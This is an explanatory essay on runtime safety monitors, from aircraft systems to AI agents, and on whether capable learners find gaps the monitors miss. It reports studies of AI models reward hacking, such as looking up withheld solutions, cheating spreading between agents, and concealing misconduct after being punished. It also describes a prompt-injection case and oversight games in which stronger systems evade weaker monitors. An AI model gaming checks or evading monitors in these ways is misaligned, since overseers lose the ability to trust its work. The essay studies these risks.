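The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. It compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. These changes are sensible for an aircraft with trustworthy pilots, but they would be harder to justify for an untrusted learner, which by Al-Eryani's argument needs a backup controller with more authority than its own. Such a backup could also overrule the learner when the learner is right, and if the backup's sensors are wrong, nothing else on board may be able to stop it.

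## Whether capable learners find what the monitor misses

The software fault behind Qantas flight 72 very rarely had any effect, partly because pilots gain nothing by looking for such faults, though a learner might. Defenders of runtime assurance expect gaps in a safety envelope to be hit only rarely and by accident, so that engineers can repair them as they come up. Sceptics expect a capable learner to find a gap and use it regularly. Laboratory experiments can test this better than flight records because researchers can vary what a learner gains by crossing a limit and count how often it crosses.

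### A circuit that picked up radio signals

An early example comes from electronics. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, in this case at 25 kHz. An evolutionary algorithm tried out different ways of connecting ten transistors, kept the designs that scored best, and recombined them. It built and tested every design in real hardware. The score was

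$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency and $k$ a constant. The lowest and highest of 20 readings, taken over two milliseconds, are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so a steadier signal scores more.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well but did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The formula does not depend on the signal's source, so a radio signal that stayed steady for two milliseconds could score well.

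The researchers foresaw that circuits could pick up the 50 Hz mains hum, so below 60 Hz the score counted only the strength of the output and gave no credit for its frequency. They did not foresee that circuits could also pick up signals from the computers. They rewarded strong output even when it was only noise, because the algorithm made no progress otherwise, and that reward favoured amplifiers.

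Other circuits depended on equipment nobody regarded as part of the experiment. Some stopped working when the researchers unplugged the oscilloscope used to measure them, and others when a soldering iron on a nearby bench lost power. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmers put in. For the same reason, engineers who test a learner only in simulation can't discover ways of acting that the simulation omits.

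The algorithm could not predict or plan, so a learner doesn't need those abilities to exploit something its designers left out. But the experiment had no safety limit, and the score rewarded exactly what the radio circuits did. It shows what happens when a flawed measure is itself the objective, which is the worst case for an envelope.

### Searching for near-collisions

ACAS X, a fixed protection system, offers a closer test. It warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend, and it succeeds TCAS, which airliners have carried for decades. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how a learning adversary searched for failures of ACAS X in simulation while the FAA was still developing the system. A failure was a near-collision, with two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

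The adversary influenced how the simulated pilots flew, but they had to obey a first instruction from ACAS X after five seconds and later ones after three. It knew nothing about the system's internal logic. For each simulated flight it received the score

$$G = \sum_t \log \rho_t + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if there was a near-collision} \\ -d & \text{if there was not} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the likelihood of what the pilots did at step $t$, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft and $R_E$ is a bonus. The first term favours plausible behaviour. The distance term gives the adversary something to learn from a miss, because a closer miss scores better.

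The adversary found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 search iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters with 1,000. Lee and colleagues also compared the adversary with random simulation on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. Random simulation found no near-collisions at any time limit they tried, while the adversary found more as its time increased.

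An engineer who saw only the results of the random test might have concluded that these encounters were safe. Both tests used the same protection system and physics, and differed only in how the pilots' behaviour was chosen.

Many of the failures happened only when a pilot flew unusually. In some, the pilot first manoeuvred hard against the instruction and obeyed only afterwards. Lee and colleagues judged such cases extremely unlikely in operation. ACAS X is also safer than TCAS overall. In one set of about six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS. Human pilots want to avoid each other, so they would encounter these gaps only rarely and by accident.

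The adversary found these situations because it was rewarded for causing collisions, and nobody would give a working autopilot that objective. A learner could still drift towards them if they happened to save time or fuel. It would do so more easily if, like the adversary, it could try thousands of variations without consequence and learn from each near-miss.

The invariance theorem already covers an adversary, so this result isn't evidence against it. ACAS X never had such a guarantee. Its designers accepted some remaining risk because the system has to tolerate slow pilots and avoid needless alerts.

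### Learners trained inside the limit

Neither experiment had a learner trying to do a useful job while a monitor restricted its actions. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used reinforcement learning to train 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, most of them with a runtime assurance monitor. They then tested each agent with and without the monitor. If performance dropped sharply without it, the agent had come to depend on it.

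The researchers found that agents sometimes came to depend on the monitor. All the pendulum agents in their main comparison succeeded with or without it. In two-dimensional docking, one group of agents succeeded in 92% of runs with the monitor and only 34% without it. Two agents trained in the same way could differ in whether they depended on the monitor, because results varied with the random numbers that started the training. Agents were less likely to become dependent when the researchers subtracted points each time the monitor intervened.

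The effect of that penalty is clearest in a docking experiment with a precomputed safe set. The spacecraft had to stay below a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres from the target to just over 0.2 m/s near it. It earned reward for getting closer, and later rewards counted for less, so it had an incentive to go fast.

| Training | Steps with an intervention, monitor on | Successful dockings, monitor on | Steps breaking a limit, monitor off | Successful dockings, monitor off |
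|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for interventions | 242 per run | 85% | 155 per run | 83% |
| Penalty for interventions | 1 per run | 88% | 1 per run | 89% |

Without the penalty, the monitor corrected the agents on about 70% of steps, and the agents finished in about half as many steps. Success rates were nearly the same in all four cases, so an operator who looked only at those would not know that one group was pushing against the limit for most of every flight.

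This isn't evidence that the agents got past the monitor. But an agent that spends most of its time at the limit will encounter any weak point there far more often than one that reaches the limit once per run. Spending so much time there also puts the agent at risk if the monitor switches itself off, as Auto GCAS does when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

Other training experiments are consistent with this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a safety filter learned to earn a reasonable reward in a grid world containing lava, but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Filtered agents broke it only a few times. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), performance fell on all three control tasks when the researchers removed both the runtime assurance and the penalty for triggering it.

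### Whether a filter costs performance

Operators would have a strong reason to weaken safety filters that made learners much worse at their jobs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not make a learner any worse. The proof assumes a perfect filter, one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone. An action counts as safe if the system can still be kept safe forever afterwards.

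The central step of the proof is short. Take the best policy that never acts unsafely. A perfect filter leaves all its actions unchanged, so a learner training under the filter can earn at least as much as that policy does. It can't earn more, because whatever it requests, only safe actions get through. Therefore

$$V^*_{\text{filtered}}(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

for every starting state $s$ in the safe set, where $V^*$ is the highest expected total reward. A learning method that converges in ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. The theorem requires training to start in a safe state, rewards to be bounded, and neither the filter nor the surroundings to change over time.

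The researchers tested this on a simulated car with two kinds of filter. The first checked that the car could still stop after each action, and the car never broke a limit while training on either of two tasks. The second used a learned estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two standard training methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

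This result supports runtime assurance, but the comparison is with the best *safe* policy, and an unsafe one may still earn more. Suppose the best safe route is worth 8 points and a forbidden shortcut is worth 10. With a perfect filter, the learner can earn at most 8. If the filter has one gap that reliably allows the shortcut, the highest-scoring policy available in training uses that gap, and an effective learning method will tend to find it.

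For complicated systems, designers usually have only an approximate filter. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter alongside the policy it restricts, states that its formal result "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a learned filter a harder test, a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the other's end of a small field, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and finished 90% of them without a violation. Adding the filter to other robots only after training raised their safety by up to 22 percentage points but barely helped them win, because they kept attempting moves that the filter blocked.

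The failures in the remaining 10% of games look more like accidents than a learned way around the limits, since a robot gained nothing by breaking one. A 10% failure rate is still far too high for an aircraft. In trials against a human opponent, the real robot stayed safe in eight of ten when attacking and nine of ten when defending.

Wu and colleagues train with the filter and keep it in operation, so dependence on it does no harm as long as it works. Hamilton and colleagues want agents that remain safe when the filter doesn't work, so they recommend penalising the agent when the filter intervenes. A designer who expects gaps in the monitor has good reason to train with the filter, penalise interventions and keep the filter in operation.

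### AI models that pass the check without doing the task

Current AI models provide the most direct evidence about highly capable learners, although the checks they face mostly test finished work rather than limit physical motion. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures it with programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, because a test contradicts the specification. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

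Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for reward hacking in ordinary benchmarks. They examined 3,810 passing attempts with AI judges, and required evidence that the model had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with confirmed reward hacking rose steeply and then fell:

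| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise supports the sceptics, because newer models exploited new openings as well as using the old ones more reliably. Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had not, and the reverse happened on only one. In most violations, the model looked up a reference solution that the benchmark's designers had meant to withhold.

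The fall in cheating is harder to interpret. Part of it occurs because a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task is then no longer counted. But Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so most of the fall is real. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because the models ran under different conditions and the reference solutions may have been harder to reach in the later runs. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models must exploit more gaps.

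Reward-hacking rates also vary widely in other tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57% of their decisions. The rate was over 80% for one kind of shortcut and 16% for a task with nothing to learn from the data. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points, so asking a learner to respect the purpose of a check is a weak substitute for closing the gap.

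### Cheating that spreads

A gap becomes more dangerous when knowledge of it spreads from one learner to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Each agent was told not to special-case or bypass the tests, and could report a faulty test instead of passing it. In most experiments, the agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected.

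The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, varied enormously with what an agent had seen:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
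| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The agents' weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. One sentence about how acceptance worked was enough to start the cheating. Of 68 single agents with an empty record, 30 cheated after reading it, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. Agents seem to have treated an accepted cheat as permission as well as a method. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, only 12 of 60 cheated, up from 4 of 60.

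An engineer who tested one of these agents alone would have estimated a failure rate of 7%. That figure is of little use for a large team that shares its work, because even a small rate per agent makes it likely that one will cheat, and most of the others may then copy the cheat. The same could happen in a fleet of vehicles that learn from pooled data. If one vehicle found an approach to a junction that never triggered the monitor, the next update could teach it to all of them.

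Vaid's results also contain strong evidence on the other side. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, on one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so rankings of models may not carry over to other settings either.

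The tasks were also designed so that no honest solution could pass, whereas a vehicle can usually reach its destination without breaking a limit. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide more evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

### Recording and repairing near-misses

Whether a learner hits a gap only by accident also depends on what people do after it first comes close. The docking experiment suggests that counting the monitor's interventions is an easy way to get a warning. If the count rose from one per run to 242, engineers would know that the learner had started to rely on the limit, even if it had never crossed it and was completing its task as often as before.

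*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) puts detectable shortcuts into computer tasks so that a program can identify reward hacking without human or AI judges. Engineers could similarly test a learner before it enters service by planting a harmless gap in a simulated monitor. This would show whether the learner uses gaps, but not whether the real monitor has any.

Once someone has noticed a problem, it matters how quickly they warn others. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single teammate's cheat that nobody had marked as accepted. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But in another experiment, where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Earlier studies that Vaid cites also found that punishing the misconduct a monitor detects can teach models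 to conceal it.

A repair can fail by closing one opening and leaving another, as the rule against mains hum did with the evolved circuits. Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material in a programming task, and replaying the agent's steps confirmed that the route was closed. But when they let agents try the task afresh, one of seven attempts found a readable copy elsewhere. After they removed the copy, no attempt in a new round with two models reached the material.

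They followed only three repairs in this way, and they claim the result only for the models and number of attempts they tested. A more capable model might find another copy. If a monitor's guarantee rests on such tests, engineers would therefore have to repeat them whenever they replaced the learner, which Simplex was meant to make unnecessary. Lee and colleagues ran a similar kind of test on ACAS X before it entered service. They found encounters in which three aircraft sent each other conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this fault and were working to fix it.

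## Whether harm outside aviation can be written as a limit on measured quantities

An aircraft suits runtime assurance unusually well. Its monitor can measure the few quantities that matter, such as height and speed, and physics describes how commands change them. Every command passes through a switch, and a manoeuvre such as a pull-up restores safety. A software agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, files and payments, has some of these in a better form than an aircraft does and lacks others:

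| What the method needs | Aircraft | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| A state the monitor can measure | Height, speed and attitude, each with some error | Files, balances and permissions exactly; what people believe or intend, hardly at all |
| A known response to commands | Flight mechanics | Exact rules inside the computer; no comparable law for how people react |
| Commands that a switch can block | Movements of the control surfaces | Calls to tools |
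| A way back to safety | Pull up, circle or land | Stop and restore a saved copy, if nothing has left the computer |

### A spending limit

Suppose an agent books travel and may spend at most £500. If $s$ is the amount it has already spent, the monitor allows a payment $p$ only if $s + p \le 500$. The backup controller makes no more payments, which keeps $s$ constant, so every state inside the envelope is recoverable. The invariance theorem therefore applies, and the agent cannot spend more than £500, however capable it is, provided it has no other way to pay.

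Contracts make this harder because they commit the agent to future payments. If the agent signs up for a service at £30 a month with a minimum term of a year, it can no longer stop paying after the first month. The monitor has to count the full £360 at signing, just as the vehicle's monitor has to count the whole stopping distance. A monitor that counted only the first month would let the agent sign 16 such contracts, recording £480 when the agent owed £5,760.

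The guarantee holds, but it covers money, which is only loosely related to harm. The agent could spend £10 on a web address that resembles a bank's and use it for fraud. To prevent that, designers have to restrict what the agent may do with its tools as well as how much it may spend.

### Limits on where data may go

The best-developed limits of this kind protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a framework for preventing such attacks, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and combines it with temporal logic.

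Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague whose address is in a recent email. One language model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python to find the email, extract the address and send the minutes. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the address. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools.

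Text in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email. But the text can still change a value. An attacker might get the second model to return the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the minutes there.

CaMeL therefore attaches two labels to every value, one for the sources it came from and one for who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". If only staff may read the minutes, the policy blocks any call that would send them to an outside address, however persuasive the email was.

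*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, while keeping task performance comparable. This is good evidence that the method carries over to software. The interpreter can block an attack without analyzing it, so it doesn't need to become more sophisticated as attacks do.

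CaMeL defends against attacks from outside, though, and relies on the first model to plan what the user asked for. If that model had a bad objective of its own, separating it from the email would not help, and only the policies would still restrict it. Those policies restrict where data go, but an agent allowed to send the minutes to a colleague could also send false minutes.

A policy that checks each call separately can also miss a harmful sequence, as Boeing's limit on each MCAS activation did. Temporal logic helps because it can express rules about the order of events, such as "no payment before approval", but someone still has to think of the rule.

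### A proof that no procedure can recognise every harmful program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. People often cite it as proof that AI control cannot work. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion depends on an unusually strict definition of containment.

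They ask for a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R,D)$, that decides for every program $R$ and input $D$ whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. Their proof that no such procedure exists relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

Take any program $T$ with input $I$. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then, if $T$ ever finishes, carries out an explicitly harmful operation called HarmHumans. The new program does harm exactly when $T$ stops:

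$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

Anyone who had the Harm procedure could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the procedure does not exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to containment by requiring a control strategy to stop a program if it would do harm and allow it if it would not. A safety monitor doesn't have to meet the second condition. It can block harmless actions too, as the vehicle's monitor does when it brakes even though the learner could have steered round the wall. Blocking every action would contain any program, but a useful monitor blocks only those that fail a test it can carry out.

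The monitor also does not have to predict what the program will do. In the proof, all the harm comes from a single operation. If that operation has to pass through a switch, the switch can block it when the program calls it. The spending limit works the same way. No procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever try to spend £501, but refusing the payment takes one addition and one comparison.

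Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but object that a superintelligence would need an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. This is a strong objection to verifying the program, but a much weaker one to a monitor that leaves the program unrestricted and checks its actions one at a time.

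The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a related answer in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson. He wrote that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems so that they can be verified.

The proof assumes that harmful operations are already labelled as harmful. An email, a share purchase or an order for synthetic DNA can be harmless or disastrous, and the tool call may look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the world outside the computer.

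### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to supply that knowledge in mathematical form. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
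- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In runtime assurance, these correspond to the designers' model, the safety envelope and the proof of the invariance theorem. The guarantee can also cover a set $W$ of world models when the designers can't tell which is right. In a simple form, it is

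$$P_w(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the risk that society has agreed to accept.

The proposal is more ambitious than runtime assurance because the definition requires the world model to cover *all* potential future effects relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible. The model for a vehicle approaching a wall must account for brakes, slopes and weather, while the model for an agent that writes to the public might have to account for what millions of readers do next.

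Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A million miles driven without a failure is weak evidence about a car's next million if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

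The present state of AI has been compared to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4%. The comparison is a fair argument for better theory, but a bridge has a few measurable loads, which engineers can calculate without defining "harm".

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a specification that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, though Dalrymple and colleagues grant that neither is easy to formalise, and they suggest using several specifications at once. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm is necessarily incomplete,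 and proposes safety bounds enforced by physical means, independently of software.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a simpler objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the proposal has "just moved it around a bit", because developers now have to show that the world model matches the world. A line of arithmetic shows how much this matters. If $\delta$ is the probability that no model in $W$ is accurate, then

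$$P(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

Suppose the verifier proves a risk of at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance, $\delta$, that the world model is badly wrong. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof can't bring it below that. Dalrymple and colleagues could answer that an explicit world model gives critics something to inspect, unlike a record of passed tests. That is an advantage, but we still wouldn't know how large $\delta$ is.

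### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

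The programme has since cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he made this decision because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. His leading idea for a demonstration had become a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on.

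According to ARIA (2026), Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027.

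Software is a sensible place to start because designers can state its rules exactly. Ammann cites HACMS, a DARPA programme in which formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with system size, and Ammann hopes AI tools will change that.

The stated reasons for the change of course were the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so it isn't evidence that the wider idea failed. But a firewall needs no definition of harm to humans, so even a complete success would leave the hardest part of the 2024 proposal untested. Like the critics, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit.

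The programme's list of later applications still includes a form of runtime assurance in which engineers would certify the behaviour of the system as a whole.

### What a proof leaves out

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the most detailed case against such guarantees. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has symbolic rules complete enough to prove how an AI system will affect bodies, minds or societies.

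One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof about the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

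Biology is harder still. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder, because nobody can say in advance whose mind to simulate, and a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

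A reader objected that Dickson had chosen a much harder question than the proposals require. Their example was a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The proof doesn't require simulating a body, because the machine can compare each order with a list and engineers can verify the comparison. In effect, this turns a prediction about harm into a limit on something the machine can measure, but it misses every pathogen that isn't on the list.

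Another reader in the same discussion made a similar distinction for software. A program can carry a proof about its own behaviour, such as that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program's ordinary-looking requests won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, because that proof would need a description of everything the program might affect.

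Dickson's argument is therefore strong against a guarantee of no harm, and weak against limits on particular quantities or actions.

### Foundation models with a physical backup

Robots and vehicles might seem easier, since engineers know how to stop them. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda for machines that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. They place these models inside a Simplex architecture, where a verified controller can take over from an unverified one.

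In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a foundation model helps turn camera images and other data into a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects and the relations between them. The monitor checks safety rules against that list. If a single action would break a rule, the system rejects or modifies it. If the assumptions behind the rules no longer hold, for instance because the model's uncertainty about the scene has grown too high, the safe controller takes over. They describe this as separating capability from authority.

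A drone choosing a landing site might use a foundation model to label the ground below as grass, road or water and to mark any people. A rule could forbid landing within ten metres of a person. If the labels are too uncertain, the drone hovers or abandons the landing, and neither response depends on the model's judgement.

Zheng and colleagues suggest backup controllers that are all physical: emergency braking, collision avoidance, hovering, aborting and restricting speed. A model that gives medical advice or negotiates a contract has no equivalent. Zheng and colleagues regard verifying unrestricted general-purpose models as a long-term grand challenge, and argue that safe deployment shouldn't wait for it when engineers can assure the surrounding system.

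They also acknowledge the weak point. If a pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, the monitor's reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false description of the scene. They want each entry to carry its uncertainty and origin, so that the monitor can treat doubtful entries with caution. This helps when the model reports that it is uncertain, but not when it wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence. Testing can show where to set the threshold for intervening, but Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is empirical evidence and not a formal guarantee.

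### Guards that depend on machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think this problem affects most uses of AI in the physical world. They call a simpler component that keeps an AI system within limits a "guard". A geofence that keeps a drone inside a permitted area is a good guard because it needs only the drone's position and a map, and engineers can assure both by conventional means.

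A guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles and pedestrians. In practice that takes machine learning, the technology the guard was supposed to protect people from. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish "assuredly" guarded systems from "unassuredly" guarded ones. Their *Models are Central to AI Assurance* adds that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by a learned perception system.

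They don't conclude that such guards are useless, but recommend several layers of defence and different kinds of components, so that a single mistake is less likely to defeat all of them. The guard's task can also be much narrower than the learner's. A car has to predict whether a cyclist will turn, but a guard on a slow delivery robot could use a simple distance sensor and stop for anything solid. It would also stop for cardboard boxes, which is tolerable at walking pace but dangerous on a motorway.

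Even a narrow limit of this kind is hard to find for a language model. A monitor can measure the length of an answer, the tools the model calls and the addresses the answer is sent to, but no sensor measures whether the answer is misleading. A second model would have to read the answer to judge that, and engineers can only estimate the second model's accuracy.

### Actions with no safe state to return to

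The invariance theorem applies only if a backup controller can keep the system safe starting from any state the learner leaves it in. Once an agent has published a password or sent money to a thief, there may be no such controller. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that resilience, the strategy of accepting some failures and recovering from them, doesn't suit irreversible harm.

A monitor has to allow or block an irreversible action before it takes effect, but designers can sometimes delay that effect. If a mail server holds every message for an hour, someone can still recall up to 200 messages from an agent that sends 200 an hour. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem before the hour ends, so it has to be longer than detection usually takes. Similarly, a database can let an agent work on a copy and replace the original after a check.

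Stopping can also be harmful. If the monitor cuts off an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, some patients may be left in neither system. Database engineers solve the simplest version of this problem with transactions, which either complete or undo themselves. Longer tasks need their own procedures for stopping at each stage, which somebody has to write and test, whereas an F-16's pull-up works over almost any terrain.

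The method still fits a useful class of agents, such as those that only edit files on a backed-up machine with no outside connection. But much of an agent's value comes from dealing with people and other systems, where its actions are hardest to undo.

### When the monitor has to judge the content

If designers can't express a harm as a limit on something measurable, someone has to judge the learner's work, and then it matters how capable the judge is. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measures this by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Both players have Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. Between otherwise equal players, the weaker one wins with probability

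$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,g/400}}$$

where $g$ is the gap in ratings. A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player about a 9% chance.

A player's rating in an oversight game may not rise at the same rate as its general capability. In the model, the rating stays flat while the player is too weak to play, then rises, and flattens again once extra capability stops helping. How fast it rises differs between games and between the two sides, so some kinds of oversight remain much more effective than others as capability grows.

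With a gap of 400 points in general capability between the overseer and the stronger system, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The last two rates are close to what an overseer with no special advantage would achieve. The rate in Debate was much higher, but an overseer that fails almost half the time is still a very poor safety monitor. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

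These figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Whether the extra steps help depends on the game. If the steps are independent, all of them must succeed and the overseer has no advantage, splitting a gap of 400 points into two steps of 200 lowers the chance of success from 9% to about 6%. If the overseer's role is worth 400 points, the overall chance of success is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three. Engels similarly derives an optimal number of levels, beyond which the added risk of a failed step outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

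The spending limit has no such curve, because its monitor only adds up payments and doesn't have to judge the agent's reasons for them. Monitors that check code for hidden backdoors do have to judge, so designers who replace the learner with a stronger one would have to measure the monitors' success rate again. The four games are much simpler than real oversight, so their percentages are better evidence that success falls as the capability gap grows than of how often a particular monitor would fail.
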